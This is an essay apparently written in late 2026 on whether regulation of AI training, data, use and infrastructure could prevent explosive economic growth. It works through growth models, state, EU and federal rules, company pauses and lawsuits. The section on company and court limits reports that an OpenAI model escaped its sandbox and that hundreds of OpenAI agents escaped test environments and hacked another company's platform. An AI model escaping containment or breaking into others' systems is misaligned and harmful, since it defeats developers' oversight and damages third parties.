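# Regulatory restraints on AI as a brake on economic growth, and the global coordination they would require

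## The claim that regulation could prevent explosive growth, and the reply

The world economy grows by about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers expect that AI able to do most of the work people now do would raise that rate roughly tenfold, which is usually called explosive growth. Other economists doubt this for several reasons. One is that governments may restrict the training or use of AI systems so heavily that the acceleration never comes. The common reply is that such restrictions would have to hold across almost the whole world for decades, even though countries and firms would have strong motives to break them and AI would keep getting cheaper to build.

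Most writers on the subject set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called growth explosive when gross world product, the inflation-adjusted output of the world economy, rises by more than 30% in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review written largely at the research group Epoch AI, kept the figure but required output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out a quick recovery from a disaster that destroyed a third of world output. For comparison, the International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

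| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |

The 30% threshold for explosive growth is arbitrary. A world economy growing at 20% a year would fall below it but still double its output in under four years, so a law that cut growth from 30% to 20% would prevent explosive growth in little more than a technical sense.

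### Why growth models predict an acceleration

The case for expecting such rates starts from history. According to Davidson, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One family of growth theories explains this acceleration by a loop in which new ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because people began to have fewer children as output rose. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI systems could restore the loop by taking the place of the extra people.

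A textbook equation shows the mechanism:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L the number of workers, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A the level of technology. If only people can work, saving can add to K but not to L. Doubling the capital stock then multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of about 23%. Doubling it again costs twice as much and brings the same 23%. With too few workers to use the new capital, growth settles at the pace that population and technology allow. But if a computer running AI can do a worker's job, saving can add to L as well as K. Doubling both doubles output, the extra output pays for the next doubling, and nothing in the equation slows growth.

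The growth rate depends on the share of output that the economy saves and on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000 in computing and electricity. At that cost, growth passes 30% a year once the economy saves about a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. The $15,000 figure is the weak point because it assumes software as efficient as the human brain and a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second, and it leaves out the price of robots. They concede that if the brain performs ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. They also estimate that those prices halve every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

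The reasoning so far holds technology constant. If AI systems also do research, technology (A) improves as the economy expands, so doubling the workers and machines more than doubles output, and growth accelerates. The review accounts for ideas getting harder to find by using an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about a quarter. On that estimate, growth still accelerates as long as doubling every physical input, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by more than about 1.6.

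The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that once production no longer depends on labour, the result depends on the returns to whatever investment can accumulate. Growth eventually settles down if those returns are less than constant, while output goes to infinity if they are more than constant. This objection weakens the claim that output becomes infinite. It matters less to whether growth passes 30% for some years, because an economy just short of constant returns slows only gradually. If doubling all inputs multiplied output by 2^0.95, a tenfold expansion would reduce the growth rate by only about a tenth.

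A bottleneck, meaning a task that AI does not do but the rest of production needs, would do more damage because it limits total output however much the other tasks expand. Some bottlenecks may be technical, but a law that kept AI out of certain jobs would create one on purpose.

### The objection and the reply

Regulation is the first objection that Erdil and Besiroglu consider in their review. Lawmakers might act from a general fear of a powerful technology, to protect privacy and intellectual property, or because they are unwilling to let machines work unsupervised when liability for their mistakes is unclear. Erdil and Besiroglu find the objection more plausible than it was a decade earlier. The performance of current AI systems depends largely on compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, and computing on that scale requires large physical sites, which makes regulation easier.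 Big, visible AI failures could also frighten governments into acting.

The reply is that AI's value and falling cost would make restrictions hard to sustain. Governments that restricted it would give up an enormous rise in output, and perhaps military superiority to a rival that did not. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute and on cheaper chips, so a limit that at first binds a few large companies would eventually have to bind many more actors. Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason for the cost to stop falling before it reaches the level of the human brain, which learns on modest amounts of energy and data. Policing training runs of that size would require surveillance on a scale that no state has attempted. They therefore expect something like nuclear arms control, where states coordinate imperfectly and weapons have still spread. They conclude that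 regulation may delay the economic effects of AI but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

The exchange comes apart into five premises:

1. Without restraint, AI would raise world growth about tenfold.
2. Restraint can remove enough of that rise to keep growth out of the explosive range.
3. To do so, it must hold nearly everywhere, and for decades.
4. Countries and firms have strong incentives to defect from it.
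5. Falling training costs multiply the actors whom it must bind.

The claim that regulation will prevent explosive growth requires both premise 1 and premise 2. If premise 1 is false, growth stays ordinary whatever governments do, so regulation has nothing to prevent. If premise 2 is false, regulation can only reduce or delay explosive growth. The reply can accept both premises and rely on the other three.

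The "decades" in premise 3 comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's question of whether regulation could keep growth near its historical rate for several decades. In their terms, a ban that collapsed after ten years would be a delay, though it might still matter a great deal to the people who lived through those years.

Premise 4 depends on premise 1, as the economist Matt Clancy argued in a published debate with Besiroglu in 2023 (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). The argument that AI will be too valuable for regulation to hold back assumes that AI is very powerful. If a stubborn bottleneck makes it less powerful, the temptation to defect is weaker too. A country that gives up one percentage point of growth by honouring a restriction has much less reason to cheat than one that gives up twenty-seven.

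Clancy also had more ordinary regulation in mind, such as planning permission, clinical trials for new drugs, clearance for autonomous aircraft, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Many countries already have such rules for their own reasons, so restraint could be widespread without a treaty or any other coordination. Premise 3 would then be easier to satisfy than if it depended on a global agreement. Besiroglu answered that the prospect of vastly greater output would create pressure to remove or bypass existing constraints too. Clancy agreed that governments would eventually update the rules, but expected democratic politics to make this slow.

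In the debate, Besiroglu called it plausible that regulation would keep growth close to historical rates, and said only that he was not confident it would. In their review, he and Erdil also give uncertainty about the strength of the regulatory response as one reason not to be highly confident in explosive growth. They base their judgement that regulation is "unlikely" to prevent it on incentives and historical comparison, and do not estimate how strict a rule would have to be.

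### Would growth explode in the first place?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The forecasters disagree, but they also answer different questions, using different periods, thresholds and assumptions.

Davidson found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report his estimate as a tentative 30% for this century if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. They themselves give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by the end of the century.

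Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether economic growth would become explosive, assuming AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, which Clancy translated as output per person rising by 20% a year instead of 2%. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%. Clancy put it at 10 to 20%, with most of that probability on growth near the minimum rate that counts as explosive. He argued that machines had been taking over human tasks for a century without growth accelerating, and he expected many small obstacles, such as slow experiments and manual work, to slow AI in the same way. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each replaced a narrow piece of work, while AI could take over many tasks at once, and that investment can increase computing power far faster than it can increase the number of engineers.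 By the end of the debate, Besiroglu was recommending odds anywhere between 25% and 75%.

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the premise, though it looks only 10 to 15 years ahead. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is "extremely unlikely" over that period. They offer 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is neither a forecast nor a ceiling, and stress how uncertain the numbers are. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling incomes in 15 years would take growth of 4.7% a year. A tenfold increase would take 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times richer than at the start.

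Double-digit growth, on their account, needs five things together:

- automation must spread fast through the whole economy;
- people must go on spending heavily on what AI produces, when they might shift their money to goods that still need human labour or scarce materials;
- someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value;
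- AI must automate research well enough for technology itself to take off.

On the 4 to 5% baseline, even the strictest law could remove only the two or three percentage points of growth that AI had added. But Moll and Imas explicitly make no argument about 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with the even odds that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth this century. Erdil's own near-term expectations are modest. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US growth above 5% as roughly 2055 to 2060.

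Moll has bet money on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless US output per person rises at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year, at some point by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 on the other side, which implies a 20% probability of such a rise. Even if they won, that would show growth in only one country, at half the rate that defines explosive growth. The scenarios of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also fall short of that rate. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) gives them as 2.4% a year in the modest case, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, with 12% unemployment in the extreme case.

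Debate has done little to narrow the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written by a participant in the 2023 debate, describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that world growth would exceed 15% in at least one year before 2100. The forecasters' median estimate fell from 5% to 2.5% after they read the other side's reasons, while the experts' median stayed at 25%. Members of a smaller group then each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to state their opponents' case to the opponents' satisfaction, but their views did not converge either. The article's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people rightly stay near their initial beliefs.

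Economic models do little to settle the dispute because their results differ so widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation by Epoch AI in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. It attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to one assumption, about how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold up all the others.

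### Growth and productivity in 2026

Economic data so far show no explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small. Productivity has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. AI use is spreading quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all.

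Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures are noisy, and the Bureau's preliminary figure was 3.6%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

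AI's effect on spending is clearer. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6%. These are one-time increases in the level of output, and they exclude any productivity gains, for which Furman sees only small and debatable signs. The IMF puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as Geng and Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*.

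None of this refutes premise 1, which concerns AI that can stand in for workers across the economy, because firms have not yet used AI on anything like that scale. It does, however, constrain the models that predict faster growth. If automating 30% of tasks would bring growth of 20%, then the American economy, which the IMF expects to grow by 2.3%, must be far from automating 30% of its tasks. Otherwise, the model overestimates growth. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, with most of the transition still ahead. But they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, and Clancy pointed out that the effects of electricity and the computer are very hard to see on a chart of American growth.

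## What counts as a restraint: rules on training, data, use and infrastructure

Whether regulation can prevent explosive growth depends on what it regulates. A ban on training larger models and a requirement to publish a safety policy are both AI regulation, but only the ban could have much effect on economic output. A restraint is any rule, agreement or voluntary limit that stops, slows or adds cost to the training or use of AI. The definition is broad because a rule can affect growth whether or not its makers had AI in mind.

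Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, mentions limits on large training runs, bans on uncertified AI systems doing certain tasks, limits on access to data, and strict readings of intellectual property law. Rules on chips, electricity and data centres also count as restraints, as do the older laws Clancy had in mind, such as those on medical licences and drug trials.

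### How each kind of rule lowers output

A government could cap the compute used in a training run, require a licence for runs above a certain size, or ban training altogether. Such a rule limits the range of tasks AI can do, so people must keep doing the rest. Models that developers have already trained would remain available, so even under a complete ban on new training, output would keep rising for some years as firms put those models to work, and then the gains would run out.

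Limits on training data also restrict what AI can learn to do, but how much depends on what developers can use instead. Developers who lose access to novels can buy licences or train on other text, but if they lose access to patient records, they have few other ways to train a model on real medical cases.

Rules on use keep AI out of work it could already do. In the textbook equation, AI workers then cannot add to the labour supply in the restricted occupation. The loss may spread well beyond that occupation. If only human engineers could approve building designs, for example, new factories and data centres could be built no faster than the engineers approved their designs, however cheap everything else became.

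Limits on chips, electricity or data centres restrict the number of AI workers, because every copy of a model needs hardware to run on. These limits also affect training, but they would hold back output even if training were free. American export controls on chips work this way. More efficient software weakens such limits by getting more work out of each chip.

General laws mostly restrain AI by delaying its effects. If discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes seven, AI that made discovery instantaneous would still leave seven years of testing. The law is not responsible for all seven, because researchers testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks have to wait to see who has one. A general law is a restraint only to the extent that repealing it would let AI do more, or do it sooner. Without this criterion, every slow step in the economy would count as regulation, and the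 claim that regulation prevents explosive growth would be almost impossible to refute.

Rules that add cost differ greatly in their effect on growth. An audit costs a developer roughly the same whether its model has a thousand users or a billion, so the cost per user falls as AI spreads. If a rule requires an hour of a professional's time for every use of the model, the cost per use does not fall with wider use. Such a rule makes each additional AI worker less valuable, which slows growth for as long as the rule lasts.

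The effect of a delay also depends on whether it recurs. A single six-month review pushes later progress back by six months. But if a new model normally takes a year, and developers must finish a six-month review of each model before starting the next, the cycle lengthens from 12 months to 18 and progress from one model to the next slows to two-thirds of its former speed.

### Hard cases

A duty to publish a safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks, is barely a restraint by itself, because it takes some staff time and blocks no activity. But California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and provides for fines if they do not, so the strength of the restraint depends on what the company writes. If a company had promised to withhold any model that lacked certain safeguards, the state could fine it for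 releasing such a model. The company can remove this restraint by rewriting the promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons.

Requiring a doctor to sign off on AI advice may restrain output far more than a rule that forbids something outright. Suppose a consultation takes 15 minutes of a doctor's time and checking the AI's advice takes three. Each doctor can then see five times as many patients, but a better AI can't raise that number further while the check still takes three minutes. The limit would loosen if doctors began signing without reading, or if patients took the AI's advice without consulting a doctor.

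The effect of a copyright ruling against AI training would depend on the remedy. Damages or required licences would make training more expensive. At $3,000 a book, a million books would cost $3 billion, which the largest developers might pay but smaller ones could not. This would probably reduce the number of developers much more than it would limit what the best models can do. An order to delete a model would ban only that model, and the developer could still train another on licensed text.

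A local halt on data centres is the hardest restraint to classify because it limits building in its own area but restrains growth only if other places copy it. If one county stops approving data centres, a developer can build in the next county after a delay of a few months. If hundreds of counties do so, sites with enough electricity run short, and the halts together limit the country's compute. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that opposition is already widespread in the United States because of the centres' electricity demand and their effect on utility bills. President Trump still supports rapid construction.

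### The EU AI Act

Among other rules, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, adds prohibitions (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), including one on explicit deepfakes, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. These uses contribute little to output, so banning them has little effect on growth.

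The Act also classes certain uses as high-risk and attaches conditions such as human oversight, record-keeping and risk management. The high-risk areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and migration, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Employment here means using AI to hire, promote or monitor people, so an AI system that does an accountant's job is not high-risk merely because it replaces an accountant. Much of the office work that matters to the growth argument therefore falls outside the high-risk category.

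Even these conditions do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). A duty to label AI-generated content in machine-readable form began on 2 December 2026.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's AI Office was due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. The Act sets no ceiling on capability, but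 Article 93 allows the Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which could keep that model off the European market.

### Disclosure laws in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at frontier models. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties, all of which consist of publishing or reporting. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

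New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments every quarter.

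An earlier version of the bill went further by limiting deployment. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. The amended version uses the same template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

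Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also follows that template but adds a yearly independent third-party audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must be audited, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

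Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three states' laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there. In practice, that means every major frontier developer in the world, and moving a training run to another country would not avoid the laws. The number of covered models will also rise even if the laws don't change. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful exceeded 10^26 operations in 2026, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

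The state laws may not last in their present form. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a proposal, not yet law in July 2026, to override state AI laws.

### Sector bans and the White House Accord

Rules on particular occupations and institutions are narrower but often stricter. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars AI from talking to clients as a therapist and from making treatment decisions by itself. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and may adopt an AI-drafted treatment plan after reviewing and approving it. Much like the requirement for a doctor's signature, the ban limits each therapist's output to what one person can supervise.

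New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Because pupils produce no market output, the bans could affect growth only through what pupils learn, and that would matter little in an economy where AI did most of the work.

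The main federal measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have a board committee oversee the process. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

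In early December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord calls for companies to fix the problems they find, which could delay a model, but not to stop at any level of capability.

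A separate federal process, the voluntary review of frontier models set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026, is harder to classify. The administration had not published the review's framework by September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release. The review delays deployment if companies wait for it before releasing a model, but is closer to a disclosure rule if they don't.

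| Measure | Main requirement | Limits capability or use? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses; sets conditions for high-risk uses; requires documentation and risk management for general-purpose models | Some uses | Partly in force; high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Publication and incident reports | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Publication and incident reports | No | Starts 1 January 2027 |
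| Illinois SB 315 | Publication, incident reports and outside audits | No | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Illinois therapy law | No AI therapists | Use | In force |
| New York City schools | No student use in elementary and middle schools | Use | Announced September 2026 |
| Los Angeles schools | No student use | Use | Announced September 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No | Voluntary; first deadlines 31 December 2026 |

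None of the eight measures caps capability. Four limit use, and the other four require only disclosure, reports, internal controls or audits. Of the four that limit use, only the therapy law keeps AI out of a whole paid occupation. Even if every country copied these rules, they seem unlikely to hold growth at 3% in a world where AI could do most other jobs.

The disclosure laws could still make later restraints easier to impose. They identify the developers, set a compute threshold and, in Illinois, will create a group of auditors with access to the companies. A legislature that wanted to limit training could use the same threshold. The law firm Cooley (2026) already sees regulation moving from requiring companies to describe their risk management to requiring them to demonstrate that it works.

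### Limits on training from companies and courts

The clearest limits on frontier training in 2026 have come from AI companies themselves. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic then halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

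On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better ones. The waiting period formally restricts use, but it also slows the growth of capability because the restricted use is AI research. Anthropic can end both limits whenever it chooses.

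Companies that slow AI development together face a legal obstacle that a company acting alone does not. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that in September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Nine days later, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI, which could harm paying subscribers. The suit relies on antitrust law, a general law that predates AI and discourages restraint by forbidding competitors to agree to restrict what they supply.

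Other plaintiffs want courts to impose limits. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking, among other things, an order against developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If OpenAI could not show that, the order would amount to a ban on developing such models.

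The broadest case began on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California statute against unfair business practices. It cites the companies' own warnings of catastrophe and a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

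- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks;
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- releasing AI that its developers could lose control of.

Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would restrain AI far more than anything in the table, because it would forbid both training better models and releasing them. For now the suit restrains nobody. If the plaintiffs won and the order covered only new models, firms could keep expanding their use of existing ones, so output could still rise for a time. The order would also bind only the companies named in the suit, so every other developer would be free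 to catch up.

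## How much growth a restriction can remove

The rules in force at the end of 2026 would barely slow an economy in which AI could do most jobs, but a stricter rule might slow it considerably. A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives a rough estimate of how strict that rule would have to be. The formula describes an economy where AI takes over most tasks and people keep the rest, and it works the same way whether people keep those tasks because machines can't do them or because the law reserves them.

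### A formula for partial automation

Suppose that output depends on a very large number of tasks, such as designing parts, checking contracts and driving lorries. Each task i receives an amount of input I_i, which stands for workers and equipment together. Erdil and Besiroglu combine the tasks with a function that economists often use for this purpose:

Y = A × (average of I_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

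Y is output, A is productivity, and ρ (rho) describes how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If ρ is negative, extra work makes up for little, and a neglected task holds back everything else. The further ρ is below zero, the worse this gets.

The effect of automation follows in four steps.

1. Before AI, the economy does best by spreading its total input I evenly. Every task gets I, and output is A × I.
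2. AI makes all but a share f of the tasks nearly free, so the input to them grows without limit. With a negative ρ, a very large number raised to the power ρ is almost zero. The automated tasks therefore add nothing to the average and no longer hold anything back.
3. The workers and equipment that used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. The same total I now covers only a share f of the tasks, so each gets I/f.
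4. The average is now f × (I/f)^ρ. Raising it to the power 1/ρ gives Y = A × f^(1/ρ) × I/f, which equals A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Output therefore rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is the product of two smaller factors. The first, 1/f, comes from moving people and equipment to the tasks that still need them. The second, f^(1/ρ), comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting output. At ρ = −1 the two are equal and output rises by a factor of 1/f², so if people keep a tenth of the tasks, each factor is ten and output rises a hundredfold.

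| Share of tasks that people keep (f) | Output rises by a factor of | Growth per year if this takes 10 years | Growth per year if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 58% | 26% |
| 25% | 16 | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 4 | 15% | 7% |

The hundredfold case is Erdil and Besiroglu's example, and the other rows use the same formula. Their choice of ρ = −1 is fairly cautious because it is near the low end of the plausible range they cite, −1.2 to −0.14, which comes from estimates of how easily capital can replace labour in the American economy.

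### How many tasks a rule would have to cover

A law that reserves tasks for people keeps f high. At ρ = −1, people would have to keep about 27% of all tasks to hold average growth below 30% during a ten-year transition. If ordinary progress adds another 3% a year, the figure rises to 31%. Besiroglu gave a similar figure in his debate with Clancy, saying that the bottleneck argument needs something like a quarter of tasks to resist automation.

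The speed of the transition matters just as much. The law would have to reserve more than half of all tasks if AI could spread through the economy in five years, but only 7% if the spread took twenty years for other reasons. A restriction can therefore work by covering much of the economy or by slowing automation, and a rule that combined the two could be milder in both respects.

Average growth rates also make a restriction look more effective than it is, because they hide how fast growth becomes in the later years. If automation rises at a steady pace from no tasks to 75% of them over ten years, output grows by 17% in the first year and 69% in the last, because each further task that AI takes over frees workers for a smaller remaining set. Growth passes 30% in the seventh year. To keep it below 30% at the same pace of automation, the law would have to stop further automation while people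 still did about 55% of the tasks.

Keeping growth ordinary is far harder than keeping it below 30% a year. To limit AI's contribution to two percentage points a year for ten years, regulation would have to hold the total gain in output from AI to 22% and reserve about 90% of all tasks for people. Someone who says that regulation will prevent explosive growth may have either outcome in mind, but keeping growth ordinary would require something close to a general ban on using AI for work.

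Reserving a quarter of all tasks for people one occupation at a time would take many laws. The Illinois ban on AI therapists covers only a small part of one occupation. A general rule requiring human supervision could reserve the same share much more simply. If a person had to check every piece of AI work, and checking took a third as long as the work used to take, people would in effect keep a third of every job. By the formula, output would then rise ninefold over ten years, or about 25% a year. If checking took a fifth as long, growth would be 38% a year. A supervision rule covering the whole economy would therefore prevent explosive growth only if the checks were slow.

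### What the formula leaves out

Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as a weaker argument than their others, partly because it assumes AI has unlimited capacity on the tasks it automates. They note that if AI increased the input to each task at most tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They also estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

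If the same limit holds automated tasks to ten times their former input, the table's factors of 100, 16 and 4 fall to 10, 7.3 and 3.3. Annual growth over a ten-year transition would then stay below 30% in all three cases. Limits on chips or electricity might therefore slow growth more than bans on particular uses, at least while they kept the supply of AI labour that low. Once the supply grew past that point, the reserved tasks would again become the main constraint.

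The value of ρ is uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu write that values below about −2 would block massive increases in output, but their formula gives little support for this. At ρ = −2, with people keeping a tenth of the tasks, output still rises 32-fold, or 41% a year over ten years. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, output would rise tenfold, because all the workers would move into the remaining tenth of the tasks.

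The last assumption, that workers move freely, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies a similar economy, using a figure equivalent to ρ = −2.3. It finds that if AI performed a third of the economy's work, measured by cost, with unlimited productivity and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by only 18%. If the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80%.

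| Share of tasks that people keep | ρ = −1, workers move | ρ = −1, workers stay put | ρ = −2.3, workers move | ρ = −2.3, workers stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Occupational licensing is relevant to the difference between the columns. A law that reserves medicine for doctors keeps AI out, and the usual training requirements also keep out the programmers and accountants whom AI has displaced, so the law removes both sources of the gain. In the case least favorable to growth, with ρ = −2.3 and no movement between occupations, a law that reserved only a tenth of the tasks would limit growth to about 10% a year over ten years. Over a longer period, people would retrain and the restriction would have less effect.

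A fixed ρ is also a simplification, because firms that face a scarce and expensive task redesign their products to need less of it. A builder who must wait for an engineer's signature on every design might build a thousand identical houses from one approved plan. The reserved task would then hold back output less than the formula predicts.

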